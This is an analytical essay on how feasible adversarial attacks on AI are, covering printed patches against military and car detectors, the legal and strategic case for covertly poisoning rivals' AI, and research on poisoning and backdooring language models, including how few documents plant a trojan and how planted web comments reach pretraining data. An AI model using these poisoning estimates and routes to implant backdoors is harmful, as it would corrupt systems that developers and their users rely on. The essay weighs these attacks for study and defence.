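P(success) = P(access) × P(transfer | access) × P(field | access and transfer)

An army that captures a drone learns about its model and can also practice on it. If the probability of access stays at 0.6, but the pattern transfers 80 percent of the time with access and 5 percent without it, the overall transfer rate is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. If practice also raises the last figure from 0.4 to 0.5, the attack succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, twice the earlier answer. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. For example, a big, garish pattern shows up better from far away, but people are more likely to notice it.

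### RAND's feasibility study

The RAND Corporation studied these hurdles for the Office of the Secretary of Defense in work completed in August 2021. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces using AI to look for a valuable enemy asset in ordinary images, radar images and intercepted speech, and asked whether the enemy could make the AI miss it. They left out decoys and attacks in which the enemy breaks into a network and edits the data.

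The first experiment measured how much an attacker's inside knowledge of the model matters. It used FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, on a small image classifier that classified 73 percent of clean images correctly.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
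| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret did little to protect it. But this attacker could edit every pixel, and the attacker and defender took their training images from the same fairly uniform collection, which may have made transfer unusually easy.

The attack worked much less well in the outdoor test. The team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, then put them on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. Patches pasted digitally into images cut detection to nearly zero, but printed patches disrupted detection only when the drone flew low. In the team's illustrated examples, the detectors reported the Jeep as two objects instead of missing it. Above about 100 feet, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Zhang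 and colleagues concluded that hiding something from realistic surveillance distances might take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

They also calculated that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would fail to hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still spot the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated. But neighboring frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The detector might therefore miss the vehicle for a whole pass before spotting it easily on the next one.

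The radar experiment was a simulation. Small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57 percent to 32 percent, but retraining the detector on examples with reflectors raised it back to 56 percent. Once a defender discovers an attack like this, it may never work again, but an attack that hides something is hard to discover. Human checks can also miss it. In RAND's scenario, people reviewed only what the AI had flagged, so they would never see an asset that the AI missed.

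RAND recommended combining several sensors, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar, but its own case study shows the limits of this advice. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car was not under attack, but its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier path each time. Sensors can fail together on an unusual scene, and software can mishandle what they do detect.

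The study mainly found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. That seems right for patches seen from high altitude, but the outdoor evidence came from one Jeep, one property and three detectors. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert conditions, and one of those often misclassified the Jeep as a building.

Elie Alhajjar of the US Military Academy was more worried. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022), Alhajjar pointed out that armies most want to use AI in enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over what the sensors see and plenty of time to prepare. Alhajjar gave no field results, but the point exposes a gap in RAND's argument about hurdles, because an enemy who controls the ground can sometimes choose the background and the route of approach, which makes some of those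 hurdles easier to clear.

### Newer tests on cars and drones

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands. The attacks used stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars' cameras. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, an overall success rate of 6.7 percent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 percent. Poor copying does not explain the difference, because the team had first reproduced three attacks on the academic models that their inventors used, with success rates of 60 to 99 percent.

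Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that once a car's software detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the software every time it checks for one. If it checks ten times and the attack works 90 percent of the time, independently, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over ten independent checks, an attack that works only 10 percent of the time would plant a false sign with 65 percent probability. RAND studied only hiding signs, which may be harder than planting false ones.

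Aerial detectors were more vulnerable than RAND's Jeep test suggested. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches for three cars and filmed them from about 40 meters in a side street and about 60 meters over a parking lot. A poster roughly 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal in the side street, and to between 21 and 75 percent in the parking lot.

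Strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence the most in digital tests, but another design worked better outdoors, where the strips left confidence at 43 percent of normal in one test and 75 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof poster moves with the car. Training the patches on simulated rain, fog and snow didn't help. The test conditions favored the attacker, who had full access to the model, an old detector called YOLOv3. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean that a detector misses the car, because detection depends on the threshold its operator has set.

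*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for an attacker, using a patterned umbrella against drones that follow people. These drones keep their distance by keeping the person the same size in the picture. The pattern makes the software draw too small a box around its target, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were walking away. When the team had full knowledge of the tracking model, it always drew its own test drone close enough to catch, crash or attack in other ways. The umbrella also led to the capture or crash of three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, whose software the team had not seen.

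Xie and colleagues mainly studied drones following a person from within 20 meters, so their result doesn't contradict RAND's about high-altitude surveillance. This situation also suits the attacker unusually well, because the person under the umbrella can point it at the drone, and the pattern fills more of the picture as the drone approaches. Filling more of the picture probably makes the attack stronger, since the patches in GARD's APRICOT dataset also worked better when they took up more of the image. Small drones that chase individual soldiers would give an attacker a similar opportunity if their tracking works in a similar way.

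### Poisoning a language model

Most obstacles to evasion arise at the moment of use, but the hard part of poisoning comes earlier, when the attacker has to get corrupted data to the developer.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 language models, which a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained from scratch. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

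The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

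Gibberish output is easy to plant and measure, and it is not very harmful. The team did not test whether a trojan planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later stages in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also said that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any data into a training set, rather than by how many examples they could insert.

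In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in comments on public web pages would reach a model's training data. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. When they replaced comments with their own text on saved copies, 71.9 percent of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of what remained passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate that planted text would reach the training data from about 0.13 percent of pages. The calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each rate was measured among pages that had passed the previous step.

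At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. The true number could be higher, because they counted any page with comments as open to attack, and a site may require a login or delete the post. The filters also differ between developers.

Evidence is mixed on whether poisoning survives later training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favor one company over a rival, and later training on clean data removed most of the effect. Their smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that trojans that made a model take a harmful action survived three stages of clean training. Unlike in Graf and colleagues' experiments,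 larger models retained the effect better. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, one type of trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of test prompts, and another type on about 10 percent.

For these main results, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. The attack still sometimes worked with a two-hundredth of that amount. So a small amount of poisoned text can plant a trojan, and a trojan can survive later training, but nobody has yet shown that a small amount can reliably plant a trojan that survives later training in a model the size of a leading commercial one.

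None of this helps much against a military image classifier. If an army trains a model on its own drone footage, the training data doesn't include comments from public websites. The attacker would have to compromise the army's data, its supplier, or a public model that the army adapts. A military chatbot built on a commercial language model is more exposed, because that model was trained on text its developer collected from the web.

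At least one American officer has compared evasion and poisoning as weapons. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) argued that the United States should invest in ways to deceive enemy AI. He tested both kinds of attack on simple classifiers of simulated data points, which left out the effects of sensors, weather and distance. Strom also described DARPA's work with Intel and Georgia Tech, part of GARD, as "of particular interest" to the thesis. This shows that an officer studying attacks was reading about a defensive program, but not that he used anything from it.

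### Tires, wood and a cardboard box

Armies can often fool AI without any of this research. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre retells a story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, about a system built to detect people. Engineers spent six days training it with a group of Marines, then challenged eight of them to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, and none of the eight looked like that. The story rests on Root's recollection, so it illustrates the point but doesn't measure how often such tricks work.

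Satellite photographs from 2023 showed tires covering the wings of Russian bombers, but the purpose of the tires is uncertain. Many observers took them for a crude shield against drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tires on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize a plane. Moore's statement supports the idea that tires can hide aircraft from AI, but it doesn't establish that Russia intended them to do so or that they ever saved an aircraft.

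Decoys have a longer record, and they also fool people. Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators had apparently mistaken them for real launchers. Like the decoy guns in China's Gobi exercise, the copies required no knowledge of any model.

In RAND's speech experiment, a model that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered its accuracy to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a reduced audio sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. But the attack also stopped working when the team sent the audio over a radio, whereas static would still work.

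Some of the effect in tests of adversarial patches can come from simply covering things up, so an army might get a good part of the benefit from a plain tarpaulin. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof patch with a random pattern cut the detector's average precision from 56 percent to 20, and an optimized one cut it to 6. Random patterns did less well by another measure, reducing the detector's confidence by 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for the optimized patch. Woo and Lee reported no outdoor results for random patterns, so it is hard to say how much optimization added outdoors.

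None of the studies above documents an adversarial pattern or a planted trojan fooling a fielded system in Ukraine or Iran. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of them examined either war and an army with a working method would want to keep it secret. The tires are the nearest thing to a public case, but using them doesn't require computing gradients.

### What carries over best

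The programs' products work best against real systems that accept files from strangers. An attacker who uploads a picture to a commercial service controls every pixel, much as in the laboratory, and does not have to account for distance, glare or camera angle. This is why the GARD-funded tools Fawkes and DiffProtect had some success against commercial face-recognition services. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is also most useful against such systems, particularly its attacks that need only a model's outputs.

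Against military targets, the most useful product is probably GARD's work on printed patches, especially the simulated scenes for testing them. The umbrella shows that such patterns can defeat a commercial product at close range. There is little public evidence that they would work at surveillance altitudes or against several sensors. SABER's exercises should provide better evidence if DARPA publishes the results.

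GARD's poisoning attacks rank next in how well they work in the field, because getting the corrupted data to the developer remains the harder part of the attack. TrojAI's products work least well there. Trigger inversion needs a copy of the model or a close substitute, and distance, light and weather affect the printed pattern just as they affect other patches.

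## The case for attacking rivals' AI, and the law

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, has made one of the most detailed public arguments for attacking other countries' military AI. His article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the data that China, Russia and other adversaries use to train their systems. It appeared on Articles of War, a blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point. Conti was then a student at the Army's law school and was giving a personal opinion, so the article is not evidence that the government plans to do this.

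The argument has six premises:

1. Adversaries increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance, targeting and other military decisions.
2. The United States can get corrupted data into the training of those systems.
3. The systems will then make mistakes that help American forces, or their users will stop trusting them.
4. Planners can keep the damage away from civilians.
5. Poisoning costs the attacker much less than it costs the defender.
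6. The president can lawfully order it in secret.

Conti concedes several objections to these premises but thinks that protecting American troops justifies the risks.

### Dependence and retaliation

The premise that armies rely on AI is easy to support. *The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, Lawfare, November 19, 2026) reports that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision support systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The article argues that because this kind of analysis depends on large amounts of data, corrupting the data is a possible military strategy. It also warns that the consequences for civilian uses of data could be profound.

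The obvious objection is that the United States relies on AI too. Conti calls it "particularly vulnerable" because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data, and describes how a rival could respond by making target-recognition software mistake friendly troops for enemies or making logistics software neglect critical supplies. Conti answers that adversaries are developing these attacks anyway, so American restraint would not protect American systems. That is reasonable, but an American operation could still make matters worse by giving a country that discovered the poison a working sample to study and a good excuse to retaliate.

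Poisoning a commercial model that an enemy uses, as in the Iranian example, would also put all the model's other users at risk. The company could close the enemy's account instead.

### Getting the data in and finding out what it did

Conti thinks the surest way to poison a foreign system is to recruit an engineer who works on it, though also the hardest and riskiest. Other routes include university laboratories, military contractors and the places where developers store data. To show that the opportunity exists, Conti cites Paul Scharre's figure that more than 90 percent of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay after graduating. The figure would support the argument better if most of these students went home, because those who stay don't work in Chinese military laboratories.

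An engineer with enough access to corrupt the data could probably also copy the model or describe its weaknesses. Either might be more useful than poisoning the model, and the agency would at least know what it had obtained.

Finding out whether poisoning has worked is much harder. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, describes a similar problem in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). In his example, soldiers wear sunglasses that make an enemy tank's AI classify them as Red Cross staff. The soldiers see that the tank doesn't fire, but they can't see how the AI has classified them, so they don't know why. With poisoning, months or years may pass between the attack and its effect, and the enemy may discard the data or retrain the model in the meantime. Testing a trojan on an enemy drone in peacetime would risk revealing the trigger.

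Conti accepts part of this objection, warning against the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" and preferring to say that it may make misidentification statistically more likely. That is more accurate, but it gives a commander little to plan with. If a trojan had a 30 percent chance of still working, a convoy that relied on it alone would have a 70 percent chance of being unprotected.

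The two benefits in the third premise also conflict. A hidden trojan is useful only while the enemy trusts the infected system, but the enemy won't lose trust in the system until it notices something wrong. An operation could seek one benefit and then the other, but planners would have to choose which to seek first.

Conti gives no cost figures, and placing an agent in a foreign laboratory takes time and money. The claim about the defender's costs is more convincing, because an army that suspects a few poisoned files may have to check all its training data.

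### The wrong victims

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore doubts that planners could confine the damage. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), White points out that military and civilian developers share and reuse data, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system can end up in medical or humanitarian software. Once a model has learned from it, removing the effects can be extremely difficult or impossible. According to a July 2026 report from INSS, an Israeli security institute, manipulation can also harm people who never see the original, because it reaches them through a search result or a model's answer.

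Conti would limit the damage by choosing data for military tasks, such as recognizing army vehicles, and by using triggers that occur only in specific military situations. These precautions would help, but they would rule out the easiest targets, large public datasets that anyone can contribute to.

A poisoned weapon can also kill the wrong people. A drone that has learned to confuse army trucks with buses may spare the trucks, or it may fire on a bus. Conti counts "misfires" among the benefits of poisoning because they make the enemy less effective, and elsewhere warns that a misfire could cause physical destruction. Conti also expects some adversaries to keep using a compromised system as long as it still does enough damage to their enemies. In that case, the United States would have made a weapon less accurate without taking it out of service.

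Civilian deaths could sometimes be the purpose of an attack on a rival's AI. In Kwik's fictional example, an occupying army guards a town with AI-controlled guns. Its enemy gives the residents toy turtles with a pattern that makes the guns identify the toys as rifles. The guns kill dozens of people, and the public outcry forces the army to withdraw the weapons. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have 3D-printed a turtle that a Google image classifier consistently classified as a rifle. Kwik thinks the whole incident could happen today, but that seems too confident, because the researchers had full access to the classifier, while the enemy in the story would have to fool an unfamiliar model outdoors.

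Human supervision may not prevent such mistakes. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses people as "fail-safe" actors when an adversary deceives an autonomous weapon. But *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, warns that faulty AI advice can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control.

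### Other meanings of offense

Not everyone who calls for offensive counter-AI wants to attack foreign systems. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, a former official who led digital transformation at the CIA argues that defense alone is not enough and calls for a strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts. The essay's only example of an offensive capability is red teaming. Its other recommendations include training more specialists, sharing information about threats and setting international standards. The former official may have other kinds of offense in mind and be unable to discuss them, but the published essay does not support Conti's proposal.

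After a hearing on trade secrets and AI, Representative Darrell Issa asked how data poisoning might counter economic espionage against American AI companies, and whether similar tactics had ever worked for long (Issa, 2025, *Questions for the Record from Representative Darrell Issa for Dr. Benjamin Jensen*). A company could, for example, leave corrupted data where only a thief would take it. This would harm fewer bystanders than poisoning a public dataset, as long as the company's own engineers never used the corrupted copy.

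Two law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen (not the Jensen whom Issa questioned), describe a famous precedent in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They write that the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software in the early 1980s, and that the software eventually caused a major pipeline disaster. But the explosion story comes mainly from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Reagan official, and other people with knowledge of the period have disputed it.

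### A poisoned image collection

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal questions. Country A's intelligence agency secretly alters part of a free collection of two million photographs, stored on a server in country C. Country B's army uses the collection to train drones to recognize vehicles. Hospitals in all three countries use it to train their software on general images before teaching it to read X-rays.

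The agency could plant a trojan that makes the drones classify any truck with a certain pattern on its roof as a bus. This should have little effect on the hospitals, because the pattern wouldn't appear in X-rays. Or the agency could corrupt the collection more broadly, making every model trained on it less accurate. If that caused one extra mistake in every 200 scans, hospitals that read a million scans a year would make 5,000 more mistakes.

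### Before a war

The United Nations Charter forbids countries from using force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defense. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning China's data would probably not count as force. They conclude that China's development of AI is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotage as self-defense. In the invented case, the trojan alone would probably not be a use of force. Broad corruption that predictably killed patients would be harder to defend.

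Country B might still complain that A had violated its sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about how sovereignty limits cyber operations. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule of sovereignty that prohibits any cyber operations not already covered by the ban on intervention. France takes nearly the opposite view, that a foreign state violates French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means.

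Country B's complaint is weaker than it first appears, because B's army downloaded the pictures itself and A never entered its computers. Country C has a better complaint if A's agents broke into the server, but perhaps not if they submitted the pictures through the normal process. B could rely on the effects in its hospitals and drones under the French view, but would have to show prohibited intervention under the British one.

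The International Court of Justice has described prohibited intervention as a coercive act concerning matters that a state may decide for itself, known as its *domaine réservé*. Defense and public health both seem to be such matters, so the remaining question is whether the operation is coercive. Corn and Jensen say that this depends on the intended result of corrupting the data. The operation might be coercive if A meant to dictate B's actions or deprive B of a protected power.

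Making a drone overlook some trucks doesn't obviously force B to do anything. Trying to make B abandon AI for targeting comes closer to coercion, and Conti hopes that distrust will push adversaries back to slower human decisions. More ambitious aims therefore carry greater legal risk. Strangely, under the same test, harm to the hospitals might not count as intervention if A didn't intend to affect them, however careless A had been.

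Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations against China's data could be lawful, but stress that they are not recommending them. Their article summarizes a longer argument in their chapter *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023).

### Once a war begins

The law of war governs how countries fight, including how they treat civilians. White thinks this law can handle poisoning during a war, but that most poisoning would happen earlier. If A alters the photographs in peacetime, a later war does not retroactively bring that act under the law of war. But if A paints the trigger on its trucks after the fighting starts, the law of war applies to that new act.

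White proposes filling the gap with the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people through "the principles of humanity" where treaties are silent. White would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depended on the affected systems, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The trojan does better than broad corruption on the first two questions, and neither does well on the third. The main difficulty, which White acknowledges, is that lawyers usually regard the clause as part of the law of war, so it may not apply before a war either.

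White also cites Major Emily Bobenrieth, another Army lawyer, as finding a legal gap. But Bobenrieth's account of an expert panel, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (Articles of War, 2025), concludes that the problem for now is whether states will apply existing law carefully, rather than where law is missing.

Many of the rules that protect civilians in war apply only to an "attack". Bobenrieth explains that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts, defines a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure someone or damage an object. Most of the experts also counted a loss of function, but only if restoring it required new physical parts. A poisoned model needs retraining rather than new parts, so the loss of accuracy alone would not make the operation an attack, though foreseeable deaths in hospitals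 would. The US military's manual uses a different test, which is whether the effects would count as a use of force if caused by physical means, but it would probably give similar results here.

### Is data an object?

The law also forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as one. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it does not, because people cannot see or touch it. A minority would protect essential civilian data, such as tax or bank records, since losing it can hurt people more than losing a building. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position to the minority's.

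If data is not an object, A may corrupt the photographs as long as doing so doesn't foreseeably cause physical harm. If data is an object, the answer depends on what the collection is used for. Because B's army trains drones on it, A could argue that the collection is a legitimate military target. A would then have to weigh the expected harm to civilian objects and people against the military advantage it expected to gain, and refrain if the harm was excessive.

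Two other rules could limit A whatever the answer. Countries at war must respect and protect hospitals, and many lawyers extend this duty to the data hospitals need for treatment. The law also restricts the destruction of enemy property. Bobenrieth's *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* calls the rules on destruction and seizure "overlooked" in American thinking about cyber operations.

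### Precautions and responsibility

An attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A should therefore choose the trojan over broad corruption, alter only pictures of military vehicles, and test the trojan's effect on X-ray software first. Warning the hospitals would be the most useful precaution, but it would probably expose the operation. As the defender, B must also do what it can to protect civilians under its control. Bobenrieth's panel thought commanders should watch for signs of unintended behavior in AI systems, including behavior caused by poisoning.

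Suppose B launches a drone whose model A has poisoned, and the poisoning causes it to kill civilians. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, considers how far such interference makes a country the attacker. If A takes complete control of B's weapon and fires it, there is a strong argument that A becomes the attacker. If A merely deflects a missile from its target, B probably remains the attacker. Boothby leaves open the cases in between, which include poisoning.

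Kwik proposes deciding such cases by what the deceiver knew and intended. In the turtle story, the deceiver wanted the guns to shoot civilians, so handing out the toys was itself an unlawful attack. A wanted B's drones to spare its trucks, which makes A's legal position much better. But civilians may still be in danger if B discovers the trojan, because B may stop believing its drones when they report a bus and start firing at buses.

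The bus label creates another problem for A, because the law forbids perfidy, which includes killing enemies after winning their trust by pretending to be civilians. Using the label only to avoid detection may be an ordinary trick of war, but using it to drive up to B's positions and open fire may be perfidy. Kwik says lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether a pretense that deceives only a machine still counts.

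### Covert-action authority

If A is the United States, its covert actions must also comply with American law. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (U.S. Code, 2009) defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends to conceal its role. The president must find, normally in writing, that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute, but the law does not extend this limit to violations of international law.

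Conti says that poisoning falls "squarely" within these rules, with an intelligence agency in charge and the Pentagon providing technical help. The definition seems to cover it. The article's other main authority, a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, offers less support. Permission to gather intelligence about a foreign system does not include permission to sabotage it, and the statute's definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence.

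The military may also be able to avoid the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that the Pentagon can classify operations that resemble covert action as traditional military activities or preparation for future operations. The Pentagon generally informs the armed services committees after such an operation begins, while intelligence agencies must generally notify the intelligence committees beforehand. In 2018, Congress specified that secret military operations in cyberspace can count as traditional military activities under certain conditions. If poisoning qualified, Congress might learn of it only after the corrupted photographs were in hospital software.

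Pentagon policy also requires lawyers to review new cyber weapons, but Bobenrieth notes that not every cyber capability counts as a weapon. A batch of altered photographs might therefore go unreviewed.

### The research behind the proposals

Neither GARD nor TrojAI appears by name in Conti's article, the Cipher Brief essay or the legal articles by Corn and Jensen, Kwik, White, Bobenrieth and Boothby. Conti lists types of attack, including trojans and "clean-label" poisoning, which leaves the labels on training data correct. GARD paid for clean-label research, including *Witches' Brew*, but *Poison Frogs!* had already described a clean-label attack in 2018. Conti cites no measured attack success rate from either program.

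Most of the technical examples in the other articles are older than GARD or unrelated to its work. Kwik's turtle predates GARD. Kwik also shows a T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector but does not say who designed it, so it could be linked to GARD. The Cipher Brief essay mentions a 2020 paper on recovering faces from a face-recognition model, a kind of attack that DARPA left out of GARD. It also mentions a 2024 warning from NIST that existing defenses are inadequate. Corn and Jensen rely for their technical claims on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

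This is unsurprising, because articles about strategy and law only need to show that poisoning is possible. An agency that tried to carry out Conti's plan would need working methods, so it would find GARD's published poisoning research much more useful than the lawyers would.

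## Whether public funding and open release gave attackers an advantage

Before GARD and TrojAI began, attackers could already read about most of the kinds of attack the programs used and download free software for many of them. The programs mainly made known attacks easier to run and compare. They also funded a few methods that worked much better than earlier ones, which attackers might otherwise have had to wait for.

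### What attackers already had

The basic technique for evasion is older than either program. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) thought the main thing he and David Wagner had got right in their attack paper five years earlier was using gradient descent. This step-by-step search also underlies PGD and most printed patches.

Software tools were also available early. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which appeared four months before DARPA announced GARD, mentions IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Baidu's toolkit, which Albert and colleagues imagine a surveillance state using, came out in January 2020, only a month after GARD's planned start. Albert and colleagues also cite adversarial eyeglasses from 2016.

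| What an attacker might want | Public before 2019 | Later work by the programs' researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to fool a model by editing its input | FGSM (2014), Carlini and Wagner's attacks (2017), PGD (2017) | Mostly new code for old methods |
| Printed or worn attacks | Eyeglasses (2016), Adversarial Patch (2017), altered road signs (2017), ShapeShifter (2018) | APRICOT (2019), simulated green-screen scenes |
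| Ready-made software | CleverHans (2016), Foolbox (2017), ART (2018) | Additions to ART, Armory |
| Poisoning with correct labels | Poison Frogs (2018) | Witches' Brew (2020), Autoregressive Perturbations (2022) |
| Ways to plant a trojan | BadNets (2017) | Johns Hopkins framework (2020), 8,770 public models (from 2020) |
| Ways to find a trigger in a finished model | Little; Neural Cleanse followed in 2019 | K-Arm (2021), PICCOLO (2022), BAIT (2025) |

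Attackers probably gained most in poisoning and trigger inversion. The poisoning attack in Witches' Brew was far faster than the best earlier method, and TrojAI's teams made trigger inversion practical for object detectors and text. Other researchers might have done the same a year or two later, since hundreds of papers on attacks were coming out, but there is no way to check.

GARD probably also made ART larger than it would otherwise have been. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast episode, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said that university partners had written most of the algorithms GARD supplied through ART. He did not distinguish between attack and defense algorithms.

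Some people had already beaten a commercial system without the programs' help. Draper said that malware makers had fooled an AI-based detector as early as 2017. The transcript gives the company's name as "Syvance", probably a mistake for Cylance. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a July 2019 attack on Cylance in which security researchers, not criminals, got malicious files past the detector by adding text from a video game. Draper may have had the details wrong or meant a different incident, but both dates are before GARD's planned start.

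### The comparison with cryptography

Draper defended GARD's openness by comparing AI security with cryptography. When DARPA publicized the program's tools in December 2021, he said that cryptographers had "embraced transparency" and that their technology had improved because anyone could try to break it. In the podcast, he said that all of GARD's research was public and that it was "not a uniquely American project". He argued that if American software was safe but Canadian software had holes, systems that combined the two would still be vulnerable.

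IARPA made a similar choice for TrojAI. According to Reese and colleagues, it made the datasets and leaderboard public to involve outside researchers from the start, because attackers were constantly innovating and IARPA wanted talent from around the world. They admit that the program engaged the research community less than they had hoped. That shortfall weakens the case for openness, since attackers can download public files whether or not outside researchers help with the defenses.

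Cryptographers can safely publish their designs partly because a good cipher stays secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Publishing therefore carries little risk, and it lets other researchers test the cipher for free. In July 2022, for example, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had other candidates, and SIKE never became a standard.

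A neural network has no key that its owner can change after an attack, or lengthen to make attacks harder. Guessing a 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁷ tries on average, and each extra bit doubles the work. Draper said in the podcast that researchers could not yet measure the security of an AI system the way cryptographers can. He also doubted that any single defense would work forever.

The available repairs offer only partial protection, and they can reduce accuracy and require much more training. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle changes to pictures. The winning entry lowered accuracy from 79 percent to 62 percent and needed extra training on more than a billion images. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. A repair can also create a new weakness, for example by making it harder to hide a tank from a classifier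 but easier to make the classifier detect one that isn't there.

Many AI weaknesses are therefore more like a flaw in door locks that Shevlane and Dafoe describe than like a broken cipher. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete solution was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key.

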